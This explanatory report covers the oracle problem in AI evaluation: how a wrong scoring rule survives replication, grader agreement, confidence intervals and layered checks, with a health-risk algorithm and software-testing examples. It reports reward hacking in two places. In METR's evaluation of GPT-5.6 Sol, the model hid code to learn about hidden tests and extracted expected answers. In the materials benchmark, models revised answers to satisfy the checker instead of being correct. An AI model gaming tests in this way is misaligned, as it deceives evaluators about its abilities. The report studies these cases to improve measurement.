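# The oracle problem in AI evaluation: how a mistaken idea of what to measure survives later checks

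## What is a test oracle, and who supplies it in an AI evaluation?

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Laboratories use evaluations to compare models, and companies use them to choose one. Governments have begun to rely on them too. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EU AI Act names benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

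Every evaluation needs something that determines which outputs count as successes. Software testers call this the *test oracle*. It can be an answer key, a suite of tests, a scoring program, a person, or a second model that acts as judge. If the oracle rests on a mistaken idea of what to measure, the evaluation can run without errors and still give a wrong result, which many of the usual checks will then confirm.

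### The oracle in software testing

Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, explain the idea with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. A tester enters 1900, the function returns "false", and the oracle is whatever determines whether that output is correct. The input, program and output are easy to obtain, and the oracle is the hard part of the test. In this case the oracle is easy too, because the tester can look up the rule (years that divide by 4 are leap years, except for century years that do not divide by 400). For most real programs, nobody has the right answers in advance.

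Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, their 2015 survey of the field, trace the term to Howden (1978), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing*. Three years later Howden described the oracle as "an external mechanism which can be used to check test output for correctness", in a passage that the software tester Michael Bolton quotes on his site DevelopSense. Howden allowed for tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results and informal descriptions of the design. Cem Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, calls the word an interesting choice, since Greek tragedy is full of people who misinterpreted an oracle. (Blockchain oracles, which feed outside data to programs on a blockchain, and "oracle AI", a proposed kind of AI system that only answers questions, are different things.)

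Howden's definition assumes that such a mechanism exists. Elaine Weyuker questioned that assumption in the early 1980s. She called a program non-testable if nobody can build an oracle for it, or if building one would take an impractical amount of effort. Lecture slides from COINSE, a software engineering research group, list three types of non-testable program: programs written to compute an answer that nobody has yet, programs that produce too much output to check, and programs that testers misunderstand and so judge badly when they serve as the oracle themselves. The slides call the first type the most interesting.

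Much of the research has gone the same way. For Barr and colleagues the oracle problem is the challenge of telling, for a given input, the desired behaviour of a program from behaviour that may be incorrect. They treat it mainly as a bottleneck: software can generate test inputs automatically, but a person often still has to look at what comes out. They sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where the oracle comes from:

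- 317 on oracles that testers write as formal specifications
- 245 on oracles that testers derive from other material, such as an earlier version of the program, or from relations that should hold between several runs (metamorphic testing)
- 76 on obvious faults such as crashes
- 56 on coping without an automatic oracle

Testers who have misunderstood what the program is for have no category of their own in this scheme.

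Barr and colleagues imagine a "ground truth" oracle G that always gives the right answer, and add that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases. A real oracle D is *sound* if everything it accepts is correct, or D(a) ⇒ G(a). It is *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct, or G(a) ⇒ D(a). Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011) had already defined the two properties similarly in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, with examples of how each fails. An oracle with an expected value of 1⅓ is incomplete if it rejects an output of 1.3334 that is accurate enough for the application. An oracle that checks only some of a program's outputs is unsound because it will pass a program with faults in the others. Staats and colleagues think oracles are rarely sound in practice.

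In Staats and colleagues' notation, correctness on a given test is a relation between the test, the program and the true requirements, while an oracle is a relation between only the test and the program. This difference matters a good deal for AI evaluation because it means the true requirements are not part of the verdict. They can influence it only earlier, when somebody builds the oracle from an idea of what the requirements are. Staats and colleagues also consider it quite likely that the requirements people write down differ from the true ones.

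They call the true requirements the "specification", but most designers use that word for what they wrote down, so the two need separate names. The *target* is the property an evaluation's users want to know about, such as honesty or the ability to fix software faults. The *specification* is the designer's statement, written or implied, of what will count as evidence of the target.

### The same parts in an AI evaluation

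*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) applies this vocabulary to AI agents, models that act by calling software tools. The paper is a single-author preprint, but the mapping does not depend on its experiments. Its example is τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent interacts with a user played by another language model.

| In a software test | In an AI evaluation | In τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
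| Test inputs | Tasks or items | Goals for the simulated user, who writes messages as the run goes on |
| Program under test | The model, or an agent built around it | A model plus a fixed control loop |
| Test runner | The *evaluation harness*, the software that runs the model on tasks and scores the results | The software that runs each conversation and records the outcome |
| Oracle | The scoring rule | A "reward function" that compares the final state of a database with the state a reference solution would produce, and looks for certain strings in the agent's replies |
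| Test report | The reported score | The success rate |

Chen observes that people treat a benchmark's reward function as the definition of success, so nobody tests it. But a person chose that definition. According to Chen's description of the rule, an agent could insult the user throughout and still pass, provided it left the right entries in the database and included the required words. That rule may suit someone who wants to know about an agent's database work, but it is a poor choice for a company that wants to put the agent in front of customers.

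The source of the oracle varies between evaluations. Whoever wrote the questions usually wrote the answer key too, and an evaluation of programming skill may borrow tests that a project's own developers wrote for another purpose. Increasingly the grader is an *LLM judge*, a large language model that grades another model's outputs. Mughal and Bilal distinguish the mechanism that produces a verdict from the source of its authority, meaning whatever one would cite to defend the verdict. "LLM as a judge" names only a mechanism. The judge may apply a written specification, criteria that a person supplied for the occasion, or only what it learned in training. In just over half of the 83 studies Mughal and Bilal reviewed, the oracle reached its verdict without a specification. Those studies used language models to test ordinary software rather than testing the models themselves, so the proportion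 may not hold for AI evaluation. The distinction still applies, though. Behind the judge model and the answer key, a benchmark score's authority generally comes from the person who decided what would count.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a health insurer wants to put a chatbot on its website and asks an engineer to find out whether it gives safe advice. The target of the evaluation is safe advice to members of the public who write in about their health.

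The engineer needs a specification and decides that an answer is safe if it contains no false medical statement and tells the user to consult a doctor. This sensible-looking rule leaves out urgency. Suppose a man writes that he has had crushing chest pain for half an hour and that it is spreading to his left arm. The chatbot replies that chest pain has many causes, among them muscle strain, acid reflux and heart disease, and that he should consult a doctor. The answer passes because every statement is true and it refers him to a doctor, but it should have told him to call an ambulance.

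The engineer then writes 1,000 questions and lists the medical facts an answer to each one is likely to touch on. Two pharmacists review the lists and correct several mistakes.

The engineer has an LLM judge check whether each answer contains a false statement and whether it refers the user to a doctor. To test the judge's reliability, two nurses grade 200 of the answers on a form with the same two questions, and they agree with the judge on 96 per cent of them. One of the nurses may well be troubled by the chest-pain answer, but the form has nowhere to record that concern.

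The chatbot passes on 970 of the 1,000 questions, or 97 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 96 to 98. A second team repeats the whole evaluation and gets a result within one percentage point of the first. The insurer then publishes the claim that the chatbot gives safe medical advice 97 per cent of the time.

Nobody reviewed the rule after the engineer wrote it. The pharmacists compared the fact lists with medical references, the nurses compared the judge's grades with their own grades under the same rule, and the second team compared a new score with an old one. These checks could have caught a wrong dosage in the key, an erratic judge or a fluke score. They could not have revealed that the chatbot should have advised calling an ambulance, because nothing being compared mentioned urgency. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 questions describe emergencies, and that the chatbot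 answers them all with the same mild referral. The score would still be 97 per cent, but at most 70 per cent of the answers would be safe.

Salaudeen and colleagues use a similar case, in which an evaluator counts a model's harmful outputs in high-stakes medical scenarios, treats the count as a measure of safety in that field, and then claims that the model is ready for deployment. The claim's validity depends, they write, on whether the measurement covers the range of possible harms and agrees with medical standards, and counting more outputs does not help establish either.

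### Three troubles that share a name

People use "oracle problem" for at least three different troubles, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Most of the software literature deals with a *missing oracle*, meaning that there is no easy way to decide whether an output is correct. The engineer faced this problem early on, since no program can determine whether a paragraph of medical advice is safe, and used the two-question form to get around it. It is plausible that the need for an easily scored test pushed the engineer towards a rule about falsehoods and referrals, which a judge model can detect in the text of an answer, and away from urgency, which takes clinical judgement to assess.

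An *implementation error* is a gap between the specification and what the evaluation's code, items or answer key do. If the insurer's harness truncated long answers before passing them to the judge, the judge would miss referrals in the last line and mark good answers as failures. Chen's audit of τ-bench found an error of this general kind in how a scoring program and a harness interacted.

A *specification error* is a gap between the target and the specification, and it exists even when everyone follows the specification perfectly. The missing ambulance is an example. Bolton's smaller example is a calculator that correctly returns 4 for 2 + 2 but displays it in white on a white background. An oracle that compares the returned value with 4 will pass this calculator.

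The same line of code can contain either error. Suppose a leap-year test expects "true" for 1900, which was not a leap year. If the tester knows the rule and slipped, that is an implementation error, and a colleague who compares the test with the rule will find it. If the tester believes that every fourth year is a leap year, the test matches the tester's rule, so the colleague approves it and a correct program fails. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what the tester had in mind, which is hard when nobody wrote the specification down. Although the distinction is blurry in such cases, it still matters, because comparing the test with the tester's notes will reveal a slip but not a false belief.

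Each of the two errors has its own kind of check. *Verification* checks that an evaluation does what its specification requires, while *validation* checks that the specification captures the target. All the checks on the chatbot evaluation that involved the specification were verification.

The related term *construct validity* comes from psychology and educational testing, where researchers have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly. Salaudeen and colleagues call such a thing a construct, and contrast it with a criterion, which can be measured directly. Accuracy on the questions in a particular algebra textbook is a criterion, while mathematical reasoning and the safety of medical advice are constructs. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct it is said to measure. A good measure covers every component of the construct and nothing else.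 The engineer's rule leaves out urgency, which is part of safety. It arguably also measures something other than safety, because it marks down an answer that tells someone with a paper cut to put a plaster on it but doesn't mention a doctor. Implementation errors also reduce construct validity, so a benchmark can have low construct validity without having a specification error.

Salaudeen and colleagues also hold that validity belongs to a measurement together with the claim based on it, a view they describe as widely held though not universal. On this view, the insurer's 97 per cent is decent evidence that the chatbot seldom states falsehoods and nearly always mentions a doctor. If the insurer had claimed only that, there would have been no specification error. This is a fair point, and many overstated claims could easily be fixed by narrowing them. But the insurer wanted to know whether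 the advice is safe, and the 97 per cent doesn't show that.

This report is mainly about specification errors, but much of the firmest evidence concerns implementation errors, because they are easier to measure. Anyone who has the specification can compare verdicts with it one by one, plant faults to see which ones the checks catch, and recompute the scores after a repair. If the specification itself is wrong, it can't supply the correct verdicts needed to count errors, so somebody first has to argue what the target requires, and others may disagree.

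Implementation errors and specification errors go unnoticed in much the same way. Chen notes that a faulty oracle cannot reveal its own fault, since people rely on it to find faults. This also applies to an oracle that correctly implements a bad rule. In both cases the output is an ordinary-looking number. We can therefore learn something from measured implementation errors about how long a wrong oracle can go unnoticed, but much less about how common specification errors are.

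## Why do sound statistics leave a wrong specification in place?

The confidence interval around the insurer's 97 per cent reflects how much the score would vary if the engineer drew fresh questions and graded the answers under the same rule. It doesn't account for errors in the rule itself, so the true share of safe answers can lie far outside the interval.

### Splitting the error in two

Three numbers are involved here. The *target rate* is the share of answers that really are safe. The *specified quantity* is the share that would pass if somebody applied the rule perfectly to every question the evaluation is meant to cover. The *estimate* is the score from the run. They are related like this:

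estimate − target = (specified quantity − target) + (estimate − specified quantity)

This is always true, because the specified quantity cancels out. The first bracket is the specification error, and I'll call the second the *estimation error*. Estimation error has a random part, which depends on which items are in the sample. It also has a constant part if the evaluation contains an implementation error. For now I'll assume the code and grading are flawless, so only the random part remains.

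Suppose the specified pass rate is 0.80 and the target rate is 0.55. The specification error is then 0.25. The standard error of the score, which measures its random variation, is √(0.80 × 0.20 / n) for n items. If the observed score happens to be exactly 0.80, the results look like this:

| Items | Standard error | 95% interval | Typical distance from the target rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.72 to 0.88 | 0.253 |
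| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.792 to 0.808 | 0.250 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0004 | 0.799 to 0.801 | 0.250 |

With 100 times as many items, the interval is a tenth as wide, but the estimate's typical distance from the target rate barely changes. More data gives the evaluator more confidence in the wrong figure. A tiny sample would mislead people less. With eight passes out of ten, Wilson's method (a formula that suits small samples) gives an interval of about 0.49 to 0.94, which is wide enough to include 0.55.

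The last column of the table is the square root of the *mean squared error*, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. With 100 items, the variance is 0.0016 and the squared bias is 0.0625. Survey researchers have long used this measure. The National Academies' *Studies of Welfare Populations* (2002) defines bias as error that affects every implementation of a survey design, whereas variance concerns what changes between repetitions. Its example is the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey, which underestimated annual income because it asked for total family income in a single question. Asking ten times as many families the same question would not have corrected the underestimate.

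In a real evaluation, the evaluator has a score and a standard error but doesn't know that the target rate is 0.55, so they can't calculate the gap of 0.25. Anyone who already knew the target rate wouldn't need the evaluation. The case for a specification therefore has to rest partly on argument and other evidence. Salaudeen and colleagues hold that this case must be stronger when the conceptual gap between what the evaluator measured and what they claim is wider. NIST, the US standards institute, observes that claims about abilities such as mathematical reasoning often don't match what the benchmark measures.

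The random part is harder to estimate than the table suggests. The formula treats the items as a random draw from the domain, but many benchmark designers use whatever items are easy to get. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmark papers, which found that 27 per cent of the benchmarks relied at least partly on such convenience samples. NIST's *New Report*, which announces a guide to statistical models for benchmarks, also warns that common analyses may misstate uncertainty or conflate different notions of performance. These problems are worth fixing, but a better interval around 0.80 would not correct a mistake in what the benchmark measures.

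### Does the error cancel when we compare models?

Many people use evaluations only to rank models. If a bad rule affects every model's score equally, the specification error cancels when we subtract one score from another, and the ranking is unaffected. This is a reasonable defence of many imperfect benchmarks.

A statistically sound comparison can rank models wrongly when they differ in how well they suit the specified rule. Suppose model A has a pass rate of 0.80 under the rule and 0.55 on the intended target, while model B has 0.76 and 0.65. B might be a chatbot that tells people to call an ambulance but sometimes doesn't mention a doctor. B is ahead by 0.10 on the target. But with 10,000 separate items for each model, the evaluation puts A ahead by 0.04, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.03 to 0.05. An evaluator who relied on this highly significant result would choose the wrong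 model.

### What replication, preregistration and agreement test

A second team can replicate a result in several ways. Rerunning the same code tests whether the score depended on chance, such as the randomness in a model's answers. Writing new questions also tests whether the original questions were unusual. Writing new code from the written rule may reveal an implementation error. These checks are useful, but as long as the team keeps the rule, it is estimating the same specified quantity.

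In the worked example, two teams with 10,000 items each would get scores within about 0.011 of each other 19 times out of 20, but both scores would be about 0.25 too high. *EvalSafetyGap* makes the general point that a benchmark can reproduce its score while systematically leaving out part of what it is supposed to measure. A team that measured the target another way could get a different answer, but it would be comparing the evaluation with an outside measure rather than repeating it.

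Repeated use of a benchmark can make a wrong specification look well supported. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that conclusions from benchmarks with validity problems spread through the choice of benchmarks into later evaluations. By then many people may have reported similar scores, but those scores all depend on the same rule.

Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypotheses, scoring rules and analysis before they see the results, so that they can't pick whichever analysis looks best. If a model has not improved and a researcher tries 20 independent scoring rules, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one shows a "significant" change is 64 per cent. Preregistering one rule brings that chance back to 5 per cent. But preregistration doesn't correct a bad rule, because a designer who sincerely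 believes in the rule will preregister it.

There can even be some tension between fixing a rule early and fixing its faults. Kurban, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Physics as the label for measuring and correcting materials reasoning*, built a benchmark that checks models' statements about materials against physics. One of its programs checks whether a peak that a model claims to see in a Raman spectrum (a pattern of scattered light) really exists. When people reviewed the violations this program had flagged, they confirmed only 72.8 per cent of them. The team rewrote the program, reran the affected evaluations, and got 92.7 per cent in a fresh review. The paper avoids calling its rules preregistered, partly because the team revised two of them midway. Had the team registered the original program and refused to touch it, the paper would have been more orthodox and its results less accurate.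 (Researchers can also amend a registration openly, which avoids most of the problem.)

Agreement between graders measures how consistently they apply a rule. Suppose the insurer's nurse and its LLM judge each apply the two-question form correctly to 98 per cent of answers, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 0.98² + 0.02² of the answers, or about 96 per cent, which is the figure the engineer got. They would agree just as often on a form about urgency if they applied it as accurately, so the figure doesn't show whether the form measures the right thing.

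Seeking high agreement can also lead evaluators to discard useful dissent. One nurse might ignore the form and fail every answer that should have told the user to call an ambulance. If 30 per cent of her 200 answers concerned emergencies, her agreement with the judge would drop to roughly 68 per cent. The engineer would probably conclude that she had misunderstood the instructions, and would retrain her or discard her grades, even though those grades were the best evidence in the evaluation that the specification was wrong.

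### Correcting for a scorer that makes mistakes

So far the scorer has applied its rule perfectly. Real scorers make mistakes, and there is a good method for correcting the score when we know how often. Kurban and colleagues derive the effect exactly. Their scorer flags violations, and the score is the share of items without a flag. Let τ be the true share of items that contain a violation, d the share of those violations that the scorer detects, and f the share of clean items that it flags by mistake (its false-alarm rate). Then:

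reported pass rate − true pass rate = τ(1 − d) − (1 − τ)f

Missed violations push the score up and false alarms push it down. A scorer that misses nothing can therefore only understate the pass rate, and one that never raises a false alarm can only overstate it. (Kurban and colleagues call a scorer that misses nothing "complete". Barr and colleagues would call it "sound", because they define the words by what an oracle accepts rather than by what it flags.)

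Take the specified pass rate of 0.80 again, so that τ is 0.20, and suppose d is 0.90 and f is 0.05. The scorer flags 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.22 of the items and reports a pass rate of 0.78. Anyone who knows d and f can work backwards:

true failure rate = (reported failure rate − f) / (d − f) = (0.22 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.20

This recovers the specified pass rate of 0.80 exactly. The target rate is still 0.55.

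*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) corrects LLM judges' scores with a formula equivalent to one Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Without the correction, a judge that passes 90 per cent of correct answers and fails 70 per cent of incorrect ones will give a model with a true accuracy of 0.50 a score of 0.60, and a model with a true accuracy of 0.90 a score of 0.84. Lee and colleagues also account for uncertainty in the judge's error rates, which evaluators have to estimate. With this judge and a raw score of 0.30, an evaluator needs about 200 human-labelled examples for an interval narrower than 0.1, even with unlimited test items.

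Those human labels determine what the formula estimates. Lee and colleagues define true accuracy as the share of answers that people judge correct. If the insurer's nurses label answers with the two-question form, the corrected score estimates how often answers satisfy the form.

The method can sometimes get closer to the target. Suppose emergency doctors label the answers as safe or unsafe, and every safe answer also passes the form. Suppose also that 55 per cent of answers are safe, 25 per cent are unsafe but pass, and 20 per cent fail. Measured against the doctors' labels, even a perfect application of the form detects only 20 of every 45 unsafe answers, so d is 0.44 and f is zero. The same formula then gives a failure rate of 0.20 / 0.44 = 0.45 and a pass rate of 0.55, which matches the share of safe answers. The estimate improves because somebody asked the doctors a better question,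 which means somebody already suspected that the form was missing something.

The correction is somewhat fragile even as a remedy for scorer mistakes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), a single-author preprint, examines the effect of measuring a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reusing them for another model. The formula divides by d − f, which is small for a poor judge, so a small mismatch in the rates then becomes a large error. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, one judge's d − f was about 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for another's. In one case, a comparison with shared error rates was confidently negative although the true difference was positive. Evaluators can catch this problem by measuring d and f separately for each model. They have no similar routine for catching a specification error, because the labels define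 d and f.

### Two lessons from the materials benchmark

Before running any models, Kurban and colleagues planted violations in real data and confirmed that their scoring programs found every one. One program checks claims that a material is stable. A material counts as strictly stable if no combination of other compounds with the same overall composition has lower energy. Many materials fall only slightly short, so the team chose to accept anything within 0.05 electronvolts per atom. The team also tried thresholds of 0, 0.025 and 0.10, and the program passed the planted-error test at all four, with no misses or false alarms.

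The choice of threshold still matters. The Materials Project, a public database of computed material properties, uses a strict definition of stability. In a random sample of 3,000 materials, the 0.05 threshold accepted 571 (19 per cent) that the database labels unstable, and there were no disagreements in the other direction. Kurban and colleagues regard this as a real ambiguity about what "stable" should mean, not a mistake in either definition. That seems right, since someone looking for candidates to synthesise might well want the looser definition. The planted-error test could not help anyone choose between the definitions, because it only showed that the code applied each threshold correctly.

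In one experiment, four models were shown the violations the scoring programs had found in their answers and could then revise them. The pass rate rose for all four. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it rose from 0.37 to 0.64 (p ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹³), and the increase remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Simply asking the models to check their work had no significant effect, so the feedback caused the gain.

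The team then checked the revised answers for accuracy, using stricter criteria. For diffraction patterns, the scoring program accepted a claimed peak within 0.5 degrees of a real one, while the accuracy test required it to be within 0.1 degrees. Only 29.8 per cent of the final diffraction answers and 9.9 per cent of the final spectrum answers were accurate, far below the corresponding pass rates. Kurban and colleagues conclude that the models had mostly changed their answers to values the programs would accept, and much less often to the correct values. The statistics had established a large improvement in the specified quantity, but the team needed a separate measurement to find out how little of it was an improvement in accuracy.

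### The US health-risk algorithm

The best-documented case of this kind comes from American health care and predates today's language models. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that hospitals used to find patients for "high-risk care management", which offers extra nurses, appointments and coordination to people with complex health needs. By industry estimates, software of this type scored roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

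The target was need for care, but the algorithm's developers trained it to predict each patient's total medical costs over the following year, so cost was the specification. They had sensible reasons: sicker people generally cost more, insurers already hold the cost data, and one aim of the schemes was to save money. The developers also left race out of the inputs.

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They first checked the algorithm's predictions against actual costs. It did well, and Black and White patients with the same score had roughly the same costs. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5 per cent, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who stopped there would have found little sign of racial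 bias.

They found a racial disparity when they compared the scores with measures of health. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the scheme, Black patients had 26.3 per cent more chronic conditions than White patients, with an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. Black patients with the same score also had worse blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. The paper attributes this to barriers such as transport and work commitments, and to the way the health system treats Black patients. A program that predicted costs accurately would therefore underestimate Black patients' needs.

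The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The Black share of patients the hospital would automatically identify rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The Society of Actuaries had already compared ten widely used programs, including this algorithm, but it measured accuracy by how well they predicted cost. That was also the developers' specification, so the comparison could not have exposed the gap. The hospital's doctors could decide whether to enrol patients with scores above the 55th percentile, but their decisions didn't close the gap either. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, against 18.3 per cent in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. That difference could easily be chance. Picking the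 patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9 per cent.

Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new algorithms on the same data, to predict total cost, avoidable cost and active chronic conditions. The three were fairly similar on the usual measures of predictive performance. The 3 per cent of patients whom the cost predictor ranked highest accounted for 16.5 per cent of all costs, compared with 12.1 per cent for the top 3 per cent under the chronic-conditions predictor. But Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the cost predictor's top group and 26.7 per cent of the chronic-conditions predictor's. A developer who chose between the two on overall accuracy would have had little reason to notice this difference.

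A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. People who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so the count could understate need among the patients in question. If so, the true gap was probably larger. The blood tests and blood pressure readings show a gap in the same direction, so the result is hard to explain as an accident of diagnosis.

After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Because the analysis now included a measure of health, the large sample made the estimate of the specification error more precise. The manufacturer and the researchers then changed only the label, using one that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84 per cent to 7,758.

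When the study ended, that redesign was still in progress and was planned for a later version of the product. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported at the time that the study named neither the algorithm nor its developer, and that eight large insurers declined to comment. The figures describe the product in the mid-2010s and are not a reliable measure of the software hospitals use today.

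### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Evaluators sometimes see that the specification is in doubt and publish the result under several versions of it. METR (2026), which tests frontier AI models, did this in June 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tests consisted of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

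GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent setup. It had to decide how to score those attempts, and the choice made an enormous difference:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
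|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | METR's summary gives none |

The standard estimate is 11.3 hours, with a wide interval of 5 to 40 hours. Both alternative estimates still fall outside it, and the largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest. The interval reflects uncertainty under only one scoring rule, so it doesn't show how much the estimate depends on the rule.

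None of the three treatments is obviously right. Counting a cheat as a failure makes sense for measuring how often the model does the work properly, but it may understate what the model can do, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to solve the task without one. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative, which helps explain an upper limit of 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

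Detecting cheating adds an ordinary scoring problem. A cheat that METR misses counts as a success even under the standard method, so the formula for scorer errors applies. METR could in principle estimate its detection rate and correct for it. But even if METR detected every cheat, it would still have to decide how to score them.

METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement of the model's capabilities, and the largest is well beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks. Based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. This approach was sensible, but OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

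## Why can several layers of checking all miss the same error?

The insurer's engineer relied on pharmacists, nurses and a second team, who each checked some part of the evaluation. Most people would trust a result more after three or four checks than after one. How much more they should trust it depends on whether the checks tend to miss the same errors.

Suppose each of four checks misses 20 per cent of errors. If the misses are independent, the chance that an error gets past all four is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, or 0.16 per cent. Now suppose that 10 per cent of errors are invisible to all four checks, and that each check independently misses 20 per cent of the rest:

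joint miss rate = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.2⁴ = 0.101

That is 10.1 per cent, about 63 times the first figure. A fifth check would cut the first figure to 0.03 per cent, but the second only to 10.03 per cent. The invisible 10 per cent is a *shared blind spot*, meaning errors that several checks all miss because they rely on the same input, knowledge or assumption. Several evaluations that find a model safe may likewise share a blind spot, so they may not be separate evidence of its safety.

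### When some errors are harder than others

Several checks can miss the same error because some errors are harder to catch than others, even if none is impossible to catch. The standard proof comes from *N-version programming*, in which several teams separately write the same program and a vote among the programs decides each output. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. The same mathematics applies to checks, with errors in place of inputs.

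Let θ(x) be the probability that a check misses error x, if we pick the check at random from all those that people might have made. Two separately made checks will both miss error x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all errors gives

joint miss rate = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Multiplying the average miss rates of the two checks gives (E[θ])², which leaves out the variance. Because a variance is never negative, the product understates the joint miss rate unless every error is equally hard to catch. This can happen even if the checkers don't copy from each other or know each other.

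Suppose that 80 per cent of errors are easy, with θ = 0.05, and 20 per cent are hard, with θ = 0.80. A single check still misses 20 per cent of errors on average.

| Number of checks | Easy errors that all miss | Hard errors that all miss | Share of all errors that all miss | Share if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 64% | 13% | 4% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 41% | 8.2% | 0.16% |

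With two checks, the variance is 0.8 × 0.15² + 0.2 × 0.60² = 0.09. Adding this to 0.04 gives the 13 per cent in the table. The total is higher than 0.04 because the first check catches nearly all the easy errors, so 80 per cent of the errors that remain are hard, and the second check misses 65 per cent of the errors that reach it.

Voting can do even worse. If three checks vote on each error in this example, the majority misses 18.5 per cent, compared with 10.4 per cent if the misses were independent. Five checks miss 18.9 per cent, and the figure rises back towards 20 per cent as the panel grows. Most checkers miss the hard errors, so a larger panel is more likely to outvote the few that catch them. This matters for evaluators who replace one LLM judge with a panel.

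### Twenty-seven programs and a long argument

Eckhardt and Lee had almost no data on how θ varies in practice. Knight and Leveson (1986) supplied some in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same written specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.

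Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been run on several million cases in an earlier project.

The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of those cases.

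Each common fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then appeared in programs from both universities, so copying between classmates can't explain them. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically valid but can give wrong results when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, and thought none of the common faults came from the specification.

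Redundancy still helped a good deal. On average, a single program failed 0.07% of the time and a vote among three failed 0.004% of the time, so voting made failures about 17 times rarer. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have made failures roughly 600 times rarer, based on the published rates.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students, who had a stake in the method, objected to the result. They argued that the programs had been written casually and tested too little, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited a UCLA study that found very few identical faults among six programs.

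In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson noted that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The UCLA team had counted identical faults but hadn't tested whether programs failed on the same inputs, which different faults can easily cause. Knight and Leveson also reported that a NASA-led study of 20 programs, developed in much the same way as the UCLA ones, had reached the same conclusion as they had. The reply is angry in tone and gives only one side of the dispute, but its point about counting faults is correct.

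Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that simultaneous failures do harm only if the wrong outputs match, because a voter will detect when they differ. Knight and Leveson replied that a system without a usable majority has still failed. Even if Joseph is right about missiles, his objection doesn't help with pass/fail checks, because two checks that miss an error always give the same output, "pass".

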